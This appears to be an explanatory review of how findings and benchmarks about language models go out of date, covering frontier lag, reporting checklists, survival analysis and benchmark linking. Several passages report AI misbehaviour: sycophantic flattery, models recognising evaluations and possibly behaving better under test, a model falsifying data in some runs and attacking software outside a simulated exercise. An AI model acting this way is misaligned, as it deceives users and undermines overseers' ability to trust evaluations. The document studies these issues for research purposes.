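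The size of the gap also depends on which model "ChatGPT" is taken to mean. When a paper gave no version, Gringras and Salahshoor treated "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which affected 1,897 papers in the main analysis. When they instead assumed the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap fell to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous. They found 75 papers with tests after GPT-4o's release that gave the version in the full text but not the abstract, and 46 of these had used an older model. When they excluded every paper with an unversioned "ChatGPT", the median was 7.49. The gap stayed positive under all of these assumptions, so the finding that papers usually test models behind the frontier is much better supported than the figure of 10.45.

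Some of the gap comes from researchers choosing a weaker model when a stronger one was for sale. In 4,014 papers, the developer had already released a stronger model in the same family, within 90 days of the tested one. In most of these cases, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4, and some cases depend on the guess about "ChatGPT". Cost and access are plausible reasons for the choice, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure their effect.

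### Conclusions about "AI"

A study of an old model misleads readers less if its conclusion is limited to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. In their invented example, a study of GPT-4o mini with no tools and no reasoning concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract would reasonably assume that this includes the models on sale today.

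The estimate is somewhat uncertain. A language model labelled the abstracts, and a check against human labels showed that it missed about a quarter of the general conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore raised its raw share of about 42%. The two human coders also disagreed about some abstracts, and using only one coder's labels would have given a corrected figure of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. In the uncorrected labels, the odds of a general conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication.

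A team has some grounds for writing about language models as a class if it gets the same result from a dozen models by five developers, but almost none if it tested only one cheap model. The 52.5% includes general conclusions of both kinds, so it can't be read as an error rate.

A more basic objection to measuring papers against the frontier is that a result from an old model may still be right. As Gringras and Salahshoor concede, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. The ECI measures general capability, and a model ten points behind the frontier may do just as well on a task that is easy for both models. On a harder task, a smaller gap could separate a useless tool from a useful one.

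Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers with negative conclusions are negative because they used weaker models. If so, the gap should be larger in those papers than in positive ones. It was 0.29 points smaller, a difference that chance could easily produce. This doesn't show that the negative conclusions would hold if the studies were rerun, because researchers may have set newer models harder tasks. But readers can't dismiss negative papers as a group for testing older models.

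### What papers should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting the model, its configuration and the scope of the conclusion. The checklist was still open for comment in September 2026. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a medical checklist with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Iacono proposes six practices that start with describing the tested system and continue after publication.

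| What to report | VERSIO-AI | TRIPOD-LLM | Six practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider and access method | Name, version and last date of training | Exact model or snapshot, provider, access route and region |
| Test dates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice of model | Its rank within the family, and why the team chose it | No | No |
| Reasoning | Whether it was on, and how much | No | How much |
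| Tools and surrounding software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts and sampling | Prompting strategy, sampling settings and number of runs | Prompting and implementation details | System prompt, sampling settings and number of runs |
| Scope of the conclusion | Must match the evidence and the kind of model tested | Intended use | Type of claim, worded with the model and date |
| Changes after the test | No | No | Newer releases at acceptance, a small retest if needed, dated updates and a trigger for the next one |

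Gringras and Salahshoor understate TRIPOD-LLM's scope when they describe the snapshot, prompts and settings as outside it. According to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review of trial reports, TRIPOD-LLM asks for the model's name, version and last date of training. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 kidney-medicine studies and found that many left out details of the prompts and of how the team had set up the model. Still, the last date of training doesn't show when the researchers ran their test, so it can't replace a test date.

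VERSIO-AI covers what a team tested in the most detail, and it is the only one of the three that covers why the team chose that model. Only Iacono's practices address what to do once newer models are released. A journal could ask for a note on newer releases when it accepts a paper. This would take the authors about an hour and would have been useful for the dental study whose newest model was 287 days old. A retest takes more work, so Iacono recommends one only where a new model could change an important conclusion. Nobody has yet shown that different reviewers would agree on which conclusions qualify.

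Researchers follow even the simpler rules unevenly. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 71.9% of full texts described the prompting strategy. Only 21.2% of full texts on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that could use tools reported tool use. Just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to them, though the share was 3% in 2026.

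Papers in leading medical journals do better on some items. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 papers published in such journals up to June 2024, before TRIPOD-LLM existed. Of these papers, 96.9% gave a model version, but only about half gave the date of the test or the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

Figures for version reporting vary widely because auditors set different standards. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 67.8% of the medical records that named a model also gave a version, access date, sampling setting or similar detail. That share rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Iacono looked for a dated snapshot or something equally precise and found one in only 7 of 40 studies.

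Bin Tareaf and colleagues infer from their 50% figure for randomised trials that half of this evidence can't be traced to a definite model. They searched only titles and abstracts, though, so they may have missed versions given in the methods sections. But *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 23.0% of the articles it covers reported the version as required by CONSORT-AI, an older checklist for trials of AI systems. The review also notes that a report giving only the name "GPT-4" partly meets the requirement.

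Researchers may not use a checklist just because it has been published. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of chatbots for cancer patients and their carers. One cited TRIPOD-LLM, and none gave its prompts in full. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals could enforce a few items by refusing to review papers that omit them, but the two have published different versions of this rule. *Frontier Lag* requires the exact model, the kind of capability claimed and the reasoning mode, while the separate specification for VERSIO-AI requires the exact model and the test date.

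The specification's rule is better for keeping evidence current. A test date lets readers check whether a temporary fault, like the one in GPT-5.2's Extended setting, affected the result, and look up which models were ahead at the time. The rule in *Frontier Lag* would let a paper go to review without the date, and the next auditors would have to guess it.

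## How long findings about models stay true

A test date lets readers work out how old a result is, but to judge whether it still holds, they also need to know how long such results usually last. Medical researchers have measured this for systematic reviews using survival analysis, the method statisticians use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. In November 2026, two Stanford researchers published a comparable measurement for language models, based on 50 well-known findings they retested on newer models.

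### How medicine measures it

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) looked for later evidence that would have changed the conclusions of 100 systematic reviews published from 1995 to 2005. The reviews covered trials of drugs, devices and procedures, with a median of 13 trials and 2,663 participants per review.

The team recorded the first signal that each review needed an update. A quantitative signal occurred if adding the new trials changed whether the result for a main outcome or death rate was statistically significant (too large to put down to chance by the usual standard), or changed the size of the effect by at least 50%. For example, a review needed an update if it found that a drug cut the risk of a stroke by 30% and new trials brought this down to 15%. Qualitative signals included new information about harm and caveats that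 would affect doctors' decisions. The team judged these without specialists in each field.

Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal, and the median survival time was 5.5 years. But 23% had a signal within two years of publication, and 15% within one year. The signal had already occurred before publication for 7%.

The other 43 reviews had no signal when the team stopped looking. Statisticians call their survival times censored, because the team knows only that each review lasted at least until then. The team would underestimate survival if it left these reviews out and overestimate it if it assumed they would last forever.

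Suppose a team follows four reviews. Review A gets a signal after two years and review C after four. Review B came out only three years before the team stopped looking and had no signal by then. Review D still has none after six years. At two years, one of the four reviews gets a signal, so 75% survive. At four years, the team is following only C and D, and C gets a signal, so survival halves to 37.5%. Review B counts for the three years the team could observe it and then drops out of the calculation. The final figure would have been 33% if the team had left B out entirely, and 50% if it had assumed that B would last. A survival curve plots this percentage against time, and the median survival is the time at which the curve reaches 50%.

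If reviews went out of date at a constant rate, the median would also be a half-life, and the share surviving to time t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 5.5 years, 78% of reviews should survive two years (2^(−2/5.5) ≈ 0.78), so 22% should get a signal by then, close to the observed 23%.

The formula is wrong at publication, though, because it gives 100% survival when 7% of the reviews already had a signal. A review's evidence starts to age at the last search for trials, before publication. Typically, 1.4 years passed between that search and when the review was indexed, and researchers kept publishing trials in the meantime.

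The close match at two years is also partly luck. Of the 23 percentage points, 7 had built up before publication, so only 16 came in the two years after it, while the formula predicts 22. Shojania and colleagues found signals for only 4% of reviews within one year of the last search and 11% within two, so the rate seems to start low and then rise.

Some reviews also go out of date much faster than others. Reviews on heart disease and related conditions had signals at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and reviews whose original trials disagreed had them at about twice the rate, so the 5.5-year median is a poor guide to when a particular review will need an update.

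### Fifty findings tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The panel included large and small models, and only some had open weights. For each finding, they used the same test setup on every model, fitted a trend line to the results by release date, and recorded the line's value on 30 September 2026.

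They then compared that value with the original result to get a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has gone. If e is 0.2 or less, the finding has expired. Suppose a paper reported that a model gave up 40% of its correct answers when a user objected. If the trend line for newer models had fallen to 10%, e would be 0.25 and the finding would have weakened. At 8% or below, it would have expired.

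| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Failing to combine two facts to answer a question, social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, inventing names of software packages, falling for jailbreaks |
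| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked whether the cited works existed. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou later sent the same prompts to a panel of models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, but some of the others still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, the biostatistics blogger Turner (2026) interprets their results as showing that the newest models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero.

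A finding can expire well before the rate it reports reaches zero. If e is the new rate of fake citations divided by the old one, this finding would have expired when the trend line fell to 11%, with one citation in nine still fake. The newest models do much better than that, but the same threshold applies to findings where models have improved less.

A problem can persist after a finding about it expires. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 citations invented by language models. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. This is compatible with the result for GPT-6.1 Sol, because the papers in Yin's count came out before that model existed, and people may have used old or cheap models to write them. The number of fake citations also depends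 on how many people use AI to write papers. If the error rate fell from 50% to 1% while people asked for fifty times as many citations, there would be just as many fake ones.

### A half-life for findings about models

Queen and Zou report that most of the findings they tested no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Turner overstates this result in a headline warning that most claims fail "a few months after publication". Only 22 of the 50 findings had expired even by September 2026, when the oldest papers were nearly four years old.

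Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published by the Russian outlet TechInsider, that the findings that no longer hold had stayed true for about 16 months on average. Newer models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that reported the problem. A tendency to stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

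The 16-month average covers only the 22 findings that expired, so it isn't a half-life. The 28 that hadn't expired are censored, like the medical reviews without a signal, but a rough estimate can include them. The original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, so the unexpired findings were probably about 28 months old on average when the study ended. The expired findings lasted 352 months in total (22 × 16), and the others had lasted 784 months by then (28 × 28). That makes 22 expiries in 1,136 months, or about 1.9% a month, which gives a half-life of roughly three years (0.693 ÷ 0.0194 ≈ 36 months, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

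With that half-life, 63% of findings would survive two years. A chart in Gubailovsky's article shows about 60%, though the outlet credits the chart to an AI model. Only about a quarter of findings would expire within 15 months, so many of the findings behind Queen and Zou's 15-month figure must have weakened without expiring.

Three years is a little over half of the 5.5 years for medical reviews, and the gap would be wider if both were judged by the same standard. A finding about a model expires only after losing at least 80% of its effect, whereas a 50% change in either direction was enough to signal that a medical review needed updating. By the medical standard, some of the 17 weakened findings would also have counted as out of date, and perhaps some of the three that strengthened. But medical reviews pool many trials, while Queen and Zou mostly looked at individual findings, which would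 tend to be less stable even if the models never changed.

The dates of expiry are less certain than the verdicts. The oldest model in the panel came out in July 2024, so for a paper from early 2023, there are no new measurements covering the first year or more. If the effect disappeared during that gap, the panel can't show exactly when. As with the medical reviews, lifetimes are also counted from too late a date, because the models in a paper are usually some months old at publication. If they were typically nine months old, the average expired finding lasted about 25 months from the release of the model it described, not 16.

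### Which findings last

In Iacono's proposed ordering, claims that models can't do something go out of date quickly, and findings about people and institutions last longer. The list of expired findings supports the first part, but rerunning prompts can't test the second.

Differences between research areas are harder to interpret. Five of nine findings on reasoning expired, as did six of eleven on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Three of the ten findings on models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened (30%), compared with 8 of 40 in all other areas (20%), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance with so few findings. Even if the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception were a random sample of such findings, the true share that had expired could be anywhere from about 28% to 79%.

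Models have largely stopped giving up correct answers when users object, but they now more often praise something more highly because the user likes it. Both are forms of sycophancy, but the first involves a correct answer, so a developer can write thousands of questions with known answers, have a simulated user object to each one, and reward the model for standing firm when it is right. Better reasoning should help too, because a model that can recheck its own working has less reason to defer to the user.

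There is no set standard for how much praise a poem deserves. It is easiest to measure whether users like the reply, and people tend to like hearing that their poem is good. Gubailovsky recalls that in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it raved about all their ideas, even harmful ones. The company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training. So training that makes a model more popular can also make this kind of sycophancy worse.

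Other preferences may last because nobody minds them enough to fix them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes fixed tests run on four years of releases from many developers. When asked to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Similarly, models choose random numbers unevenly, and Queen and Zou found that this habit had strengthened. A developer that tests its models on mathematics and programming has little reason to notice either habit.

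A model's judgement can also improve while its answers remain misleading. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 open research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but had larger gaps between what they judged correctly and what they said plainly.

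The larger gaps mean that the better models' judgement didn't reach the reader, but not necessarily that those models reported less honestly. A weaker model that judged 60% of the questions correctly and also gave plain answers 8% of the time would have a gap of only 52 points, even though its answers were no clearer. Zyskind largely solved the problem by building a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, which raised Astra's plain answers to 95%. The model already had the information, so waiting for a more capable one would have been the wrong remedy.

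The same split appears when models review papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested twenty models on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Three models' rankings agreed more closely with the average of two human reviewers than a third human's did, although the margins of error don't rule out a tie. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognising, when the expected number was about five. It also reported recognising papers that first appeared months after its release.

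But some preferences fade, and failures of ability can persist. An early finding that models prefer abstracts written by AI no longer holds, and the trend now runs the other way. The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that "B is A", has weakened but still exists. Queen and Zou describe it as a structural limit, which would explain why general improvements haven't removed it. Someone estimating how long a finding will last should therefore ask whether developers can measure the problem, whether they have a reason to fix it, and whether more training of the usual kind would fix it.

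### What the retest can't settle

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so the half-life is probably too short for findings in general. Striking results attract citations, and some are striking partly because of luck, so a repeat would tend to give a smaller effect even on the original model. Repeating the study on the original model, if it is still available, would separate this shrinkage from real change. Developers are also more likely to notice and fix well-known failures, so an obscure finding, such as one about how models summarise legal contracts, might last longer. On the other hand, well-known findings face more criticism, so the weakest may have been rejected before they became widely cited.

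The trend lines combine models of very different kinds. Suppose a failure has an effect size of 1 in every small model and 0.2 in every large one, and neither kind improves. If half of the early models are small but only a quarter of the later ones are, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the finding appears to weaken. Queen and Zou's panel may not have this problem, but ruling it out would require comparing similar models over time. Queen and Zou also point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which catalogues mistakes in security research on language models, similarly warns against applying results from one model to others, because attacks and defences depend on how a specific model behaves.

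Some results can also get worse even when the overall trend is smooth. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked at models that judge whether a document answers a search query. For one set of queries from 2019, it analysed judgements that an earlier version of Google's Gemini Flash got right and a later version got wrong, 4,933 under one prompt and 6,854 under another. These counts leave out the judgements that improved, so they don't show that later versions were worse overall. But a company that had built its search tool around the earlier version would have new errors to find, even if the average score rose.

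Using the same prompts on every model makes the results comparable but limits what they can show. New models may have seen famous test questions in training. They may also handle the original wording well and fail on a variation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it, which a test with a single objection would miss. Old prompts can also make a new model look worse than it is. *Chasing Shadows* notes that a prompt formatted for one model can reduce another's performance.

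The hardest case to detect is when a developer trains a model to stop showing a published failure without fixing the cause. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Users would want this, but it makes a paper's own test a poor way to check whether the problem is gone.

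For example, models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", probably in part because they read text as tokens and not as letters. A developer could fix this by training the model on thousands of letter-counting exercises, or just on the strawberry question itself. Either way, the original finding would no longer hold. To find out whether the underlying weakness was gone too, a researcher would need new tasks that depend on it, such as spelling a rare word backwards or finding every fifth letter in a sentence. If the model failed those, the explanation based on tokens could still be right.

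### Safety findings on newer models

The difference between a fixed failure and a hidden one matters most for findings about safety, because a developer that confuses them may release a model it wrongly believes is safe. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired, as did a finding that models leak private details when they summarise meetings. Findings on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, weakened but did not expire.

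*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* gives some independent evidence that one kind of sycophancy has decreased. Its tests show that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends mostly on its generation, while how it does so depends on which company built it. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that newer models are less likely to abandon correct answers. The results also suggest that researchers can't assume models of the same age from different companies will push back in the same way.

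Even a large improvement can leave a serious risk if someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a jailbreak worked 50% of the time in the original paper and works 10% of the time on new models. With e at 0.2, the finding has expired. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts will work about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The same fall in an accidental error, such as a wrong sum, would help every user, but here it may only delay an attacker by a few minutes. A safety team therefore needs to know the remaining success rate and how many attempts an attacker can make, which the verdict "expired" doesn't provide.

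Safety failures can also disappear from one model and return in the next. The medical method is less suited to this, because survival analysis of the kind Shojania and colleagues used counts each review only until its first signal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. A model available for less than a week would barely change a trend line fitted across two years of releases, but millions of people may have used it. The tests in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* cost a few dollars per model or less, so a developer or an outside group could afford to run them on every release, including tests for failures that had disappeared from earlier models.

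## When the tests themselves go out of date

Running the same test on every release is only useful while the test still works. Even if no one changes its questions, a benchmark can stop working because scores reach the maximum, its questions get into training data, its answer key becomes wrong, or models recognise it as a test.

### Scores at the ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The hardest problems in its top tier, Tier 4, can take a specialist days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Only 41 problems now count towards the score, so Astra solved 40 and a later model can solve at most one more, however much better it is at mathematics.

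The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the number of tokens a model could use per problem, and fixes affecting two problems in January. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. At least 27 of the 41 problems have stayed the same since the launch (41 − 12 − 2), and Astra solved at least 26 of those. The best model at launch solved two or three of the 48 problems that counted then. The larger token allowance may account for some of the difference.

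Errors in a test can also keep the highest possible score well below 100%, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the key is wrong. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*), but its 2026 revision fixed or removed 42% of the problems. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that writes about AI, reported that scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar.

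Inconsistent marking has a similar effect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, says that the medical benchmark HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling". Astra scored only 58.3 out of 100 on it, 1.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with a gain of 4.2 points on the newer HealthBench Professional. Someone who saw only the 58.3 might think models still had plenty of room to improve on HealthBench.

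A designer can delay the point at which models reach the top score by mixing easy and very hard questions, but this makes the test less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains why. If a test's 1,000 questions are all about equally hard, they separate models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, only a few questions are close to any one model's level, so luck has more influence on its score.

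### Questions in the training data

If benchmark questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can repeat an answer without being able to work it out. This problem, called contamination, gets worse as developers replace their models. A question published in 2025 can't have been in the training data of a model finished in 2024, but it could be in the data of every model since, in which case the benchmark scores would overstate progress.

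ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because the models might have learned about these flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On that version, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%.

Contamination would produce these drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could test a model that finished training before any of the flaws became public. Neither set could have been in that model's training data, so a large gap between its scores on the two sets would point to a difference in difficulty.

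FrontierMath allows a different check for leaks, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to only some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. However, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few problems, a modest leak could have gone unnoticed.

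### Answers that become false

The answer key for SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, lists China as the world's most populous country. India now has more people, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers like this in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge published between 2017 and 2023. They picked out questions whose answers can change, used a program to look up the current answers online, and compared these with the answer keys.

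By July 2025, the answer key was out of date for between 24% (in Natural Questions) and 64% (in BoolQ) of these questions. Both benchmarks came out in 2019, so age alone is a poor guide to how many answers have become false. BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, so a model that gives an outdated answer may be correctly following an old passage.

Jiang and colleagues then put the questions to eight models and counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the key. This happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are more vulnerable, but Llama 3.2, from September 2024, had a lower rate than Llama 2, from July 2023, on all five. A model's factual accuracy probably matters more than its release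 date. An old key could therefore take more points from a more accurate model than from a less accurate one, and even reverse their ranking.

The percentages leave out questions with stable answers, so the share of each whole benchmark that is out of date must be smaller. The lookup program was also right only about 90% of the time. If every failed lookup made a correct benchmark answer look outdated, the true figure for Natural Questions would be about 14%, not 24%. Benchmark designers can keep answers from going out of date by putting a date in the question, as in "Which country had the most people in 2020?"

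### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better on tests of honesty and safety if it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning from tests for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results. References to being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% of Astra's at maximum effort.

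In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would normally count as a great improvement. However, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers and users intend), because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

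OpenAI tried a more realistic test, in which both models continued 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, starting from the same point in each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. In this test, awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour.

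A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Researchers can estimate such effects by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

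Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise, where it attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacked only for that reason. If it did, the result overstates the danger.

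Once models reliably recognise a scenario, the developer may have to stop using it. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite of three test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Putting two tests on one scale

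When researchers replace an old test with a harder one, they can't compare the scores directly. Exam boards have the same difficulty when students sit different papers, and they use a method called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

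The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Conversely, a score of s implies that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change them. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero for the scale. If two tests share no models or questions, each has its own zero, and researchers can't tell from the scores how far apart the zeros are. High scores on the second test could mean that its models are better or that its questions are easier.

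A model that has taken both tests can connect them. Suppose three models get these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 68% | Not tested |
| Shared model | 90% | 60% |
| New model | Not tested | 80% |

For simplicity, we assume that all the questions within a test are equally hard, and we set the old test's difficulty at zero. The old model's ability is then 0.75 (ln(0.68 ÷ 0.32)), and the shared model's is 2.20. The shared model scores 60% on the new test, so its ability is 0.41 above that test's difficulty, which is therefore 1.79 (2.20 − 0.41). The new model scores 80% on the same test, so its ability is 1.39 above the test's difficulty, or 3.18.

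With both models on one scale, the formula predicts that the new model would score 96% on the old test and the old model would score 26% on the new one. The original scores of 68% and 80% made the models look much closer than they are.

A single shared model links the two tests only imprecisely. If the old test has 200 questions, the shared model's score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points. Because of that error alone, the old model's predicted score on the new test could be anywhere from about 16% to 35%. More shared models would narrow the range. Shared questions can also link the tests, because researchers already know how hard those questions are, but old questions are the most likely to have leaked into training data.

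The two versions of ExploitBench show how contamination can distort a link. Astra's scores can't be used to link them, because its 100% on the older version would imply infinite ability. Sol's scores of 78.5% on the older version and 5.5% on the newer one imply that the newer version is 4.1 units harder. Given that difference and Astra's 39.0% on the newer version, Astra should score about 98% on the older one, which is close to its actual 100%. But this calculation attributes the whole drop in Sol's score to difficulty. If Sol got some of its 78.5% from memory, the newer version is less than 4.1 units harder, and the link will produce ability estimates that are too high for any future model tested only on that version.

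### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this method to link 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these provide little overlap between tests. They then estimated the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. The ECI, which was used to measure how far published papers were behind the frontier, uses the same approach.

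Epoch AI can compare a weak model tested only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a strong one tested only on FrontierMath, because other models' scores on tests of intermediate difficulty link the two. In the data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath.

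The ECI treats each benchmark's average score as if it were the result of one question. It also adds a slope to the formula, a number specific to each benchmark that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well but soon reaches its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. At the frontier's pace of about 12.5 points a year, a benchmark like ARC-AGI would go from hard to easy in about a year, and one like WeirdML in nearly three.

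A single ECI value has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The same ten-point gap corresponds to different score gains on different tests. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

A model's value can also shift slightly after publication, even if it has no new scores, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results come in. A paper that uses the ECI should therefore give the date of the values. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty because few models have done well on these benchmarks yet.

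The method also depends on enough overlap between sets of results. Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The internal scores can't be compared directly with the public ones because too few results connect the two datasets, according to *Epoch AI*, an online page of notes by hugobowne.

A larger problem is that a single score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. In Epoch AI's data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI of 133.6 and scored 9% on the mock AIME. GPT-4.1 nano had a lower ECI, 129.9, but scored 29%. A school using ECI to choose between them for a mathematics tutor would have picked the model with the lower mathematics score. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields, with some Claude models doing better than predicted on programming and worse on a test that uses images.

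Epoch AI now also publishes separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is relatively good at mathematics. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these values can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software, because the method scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

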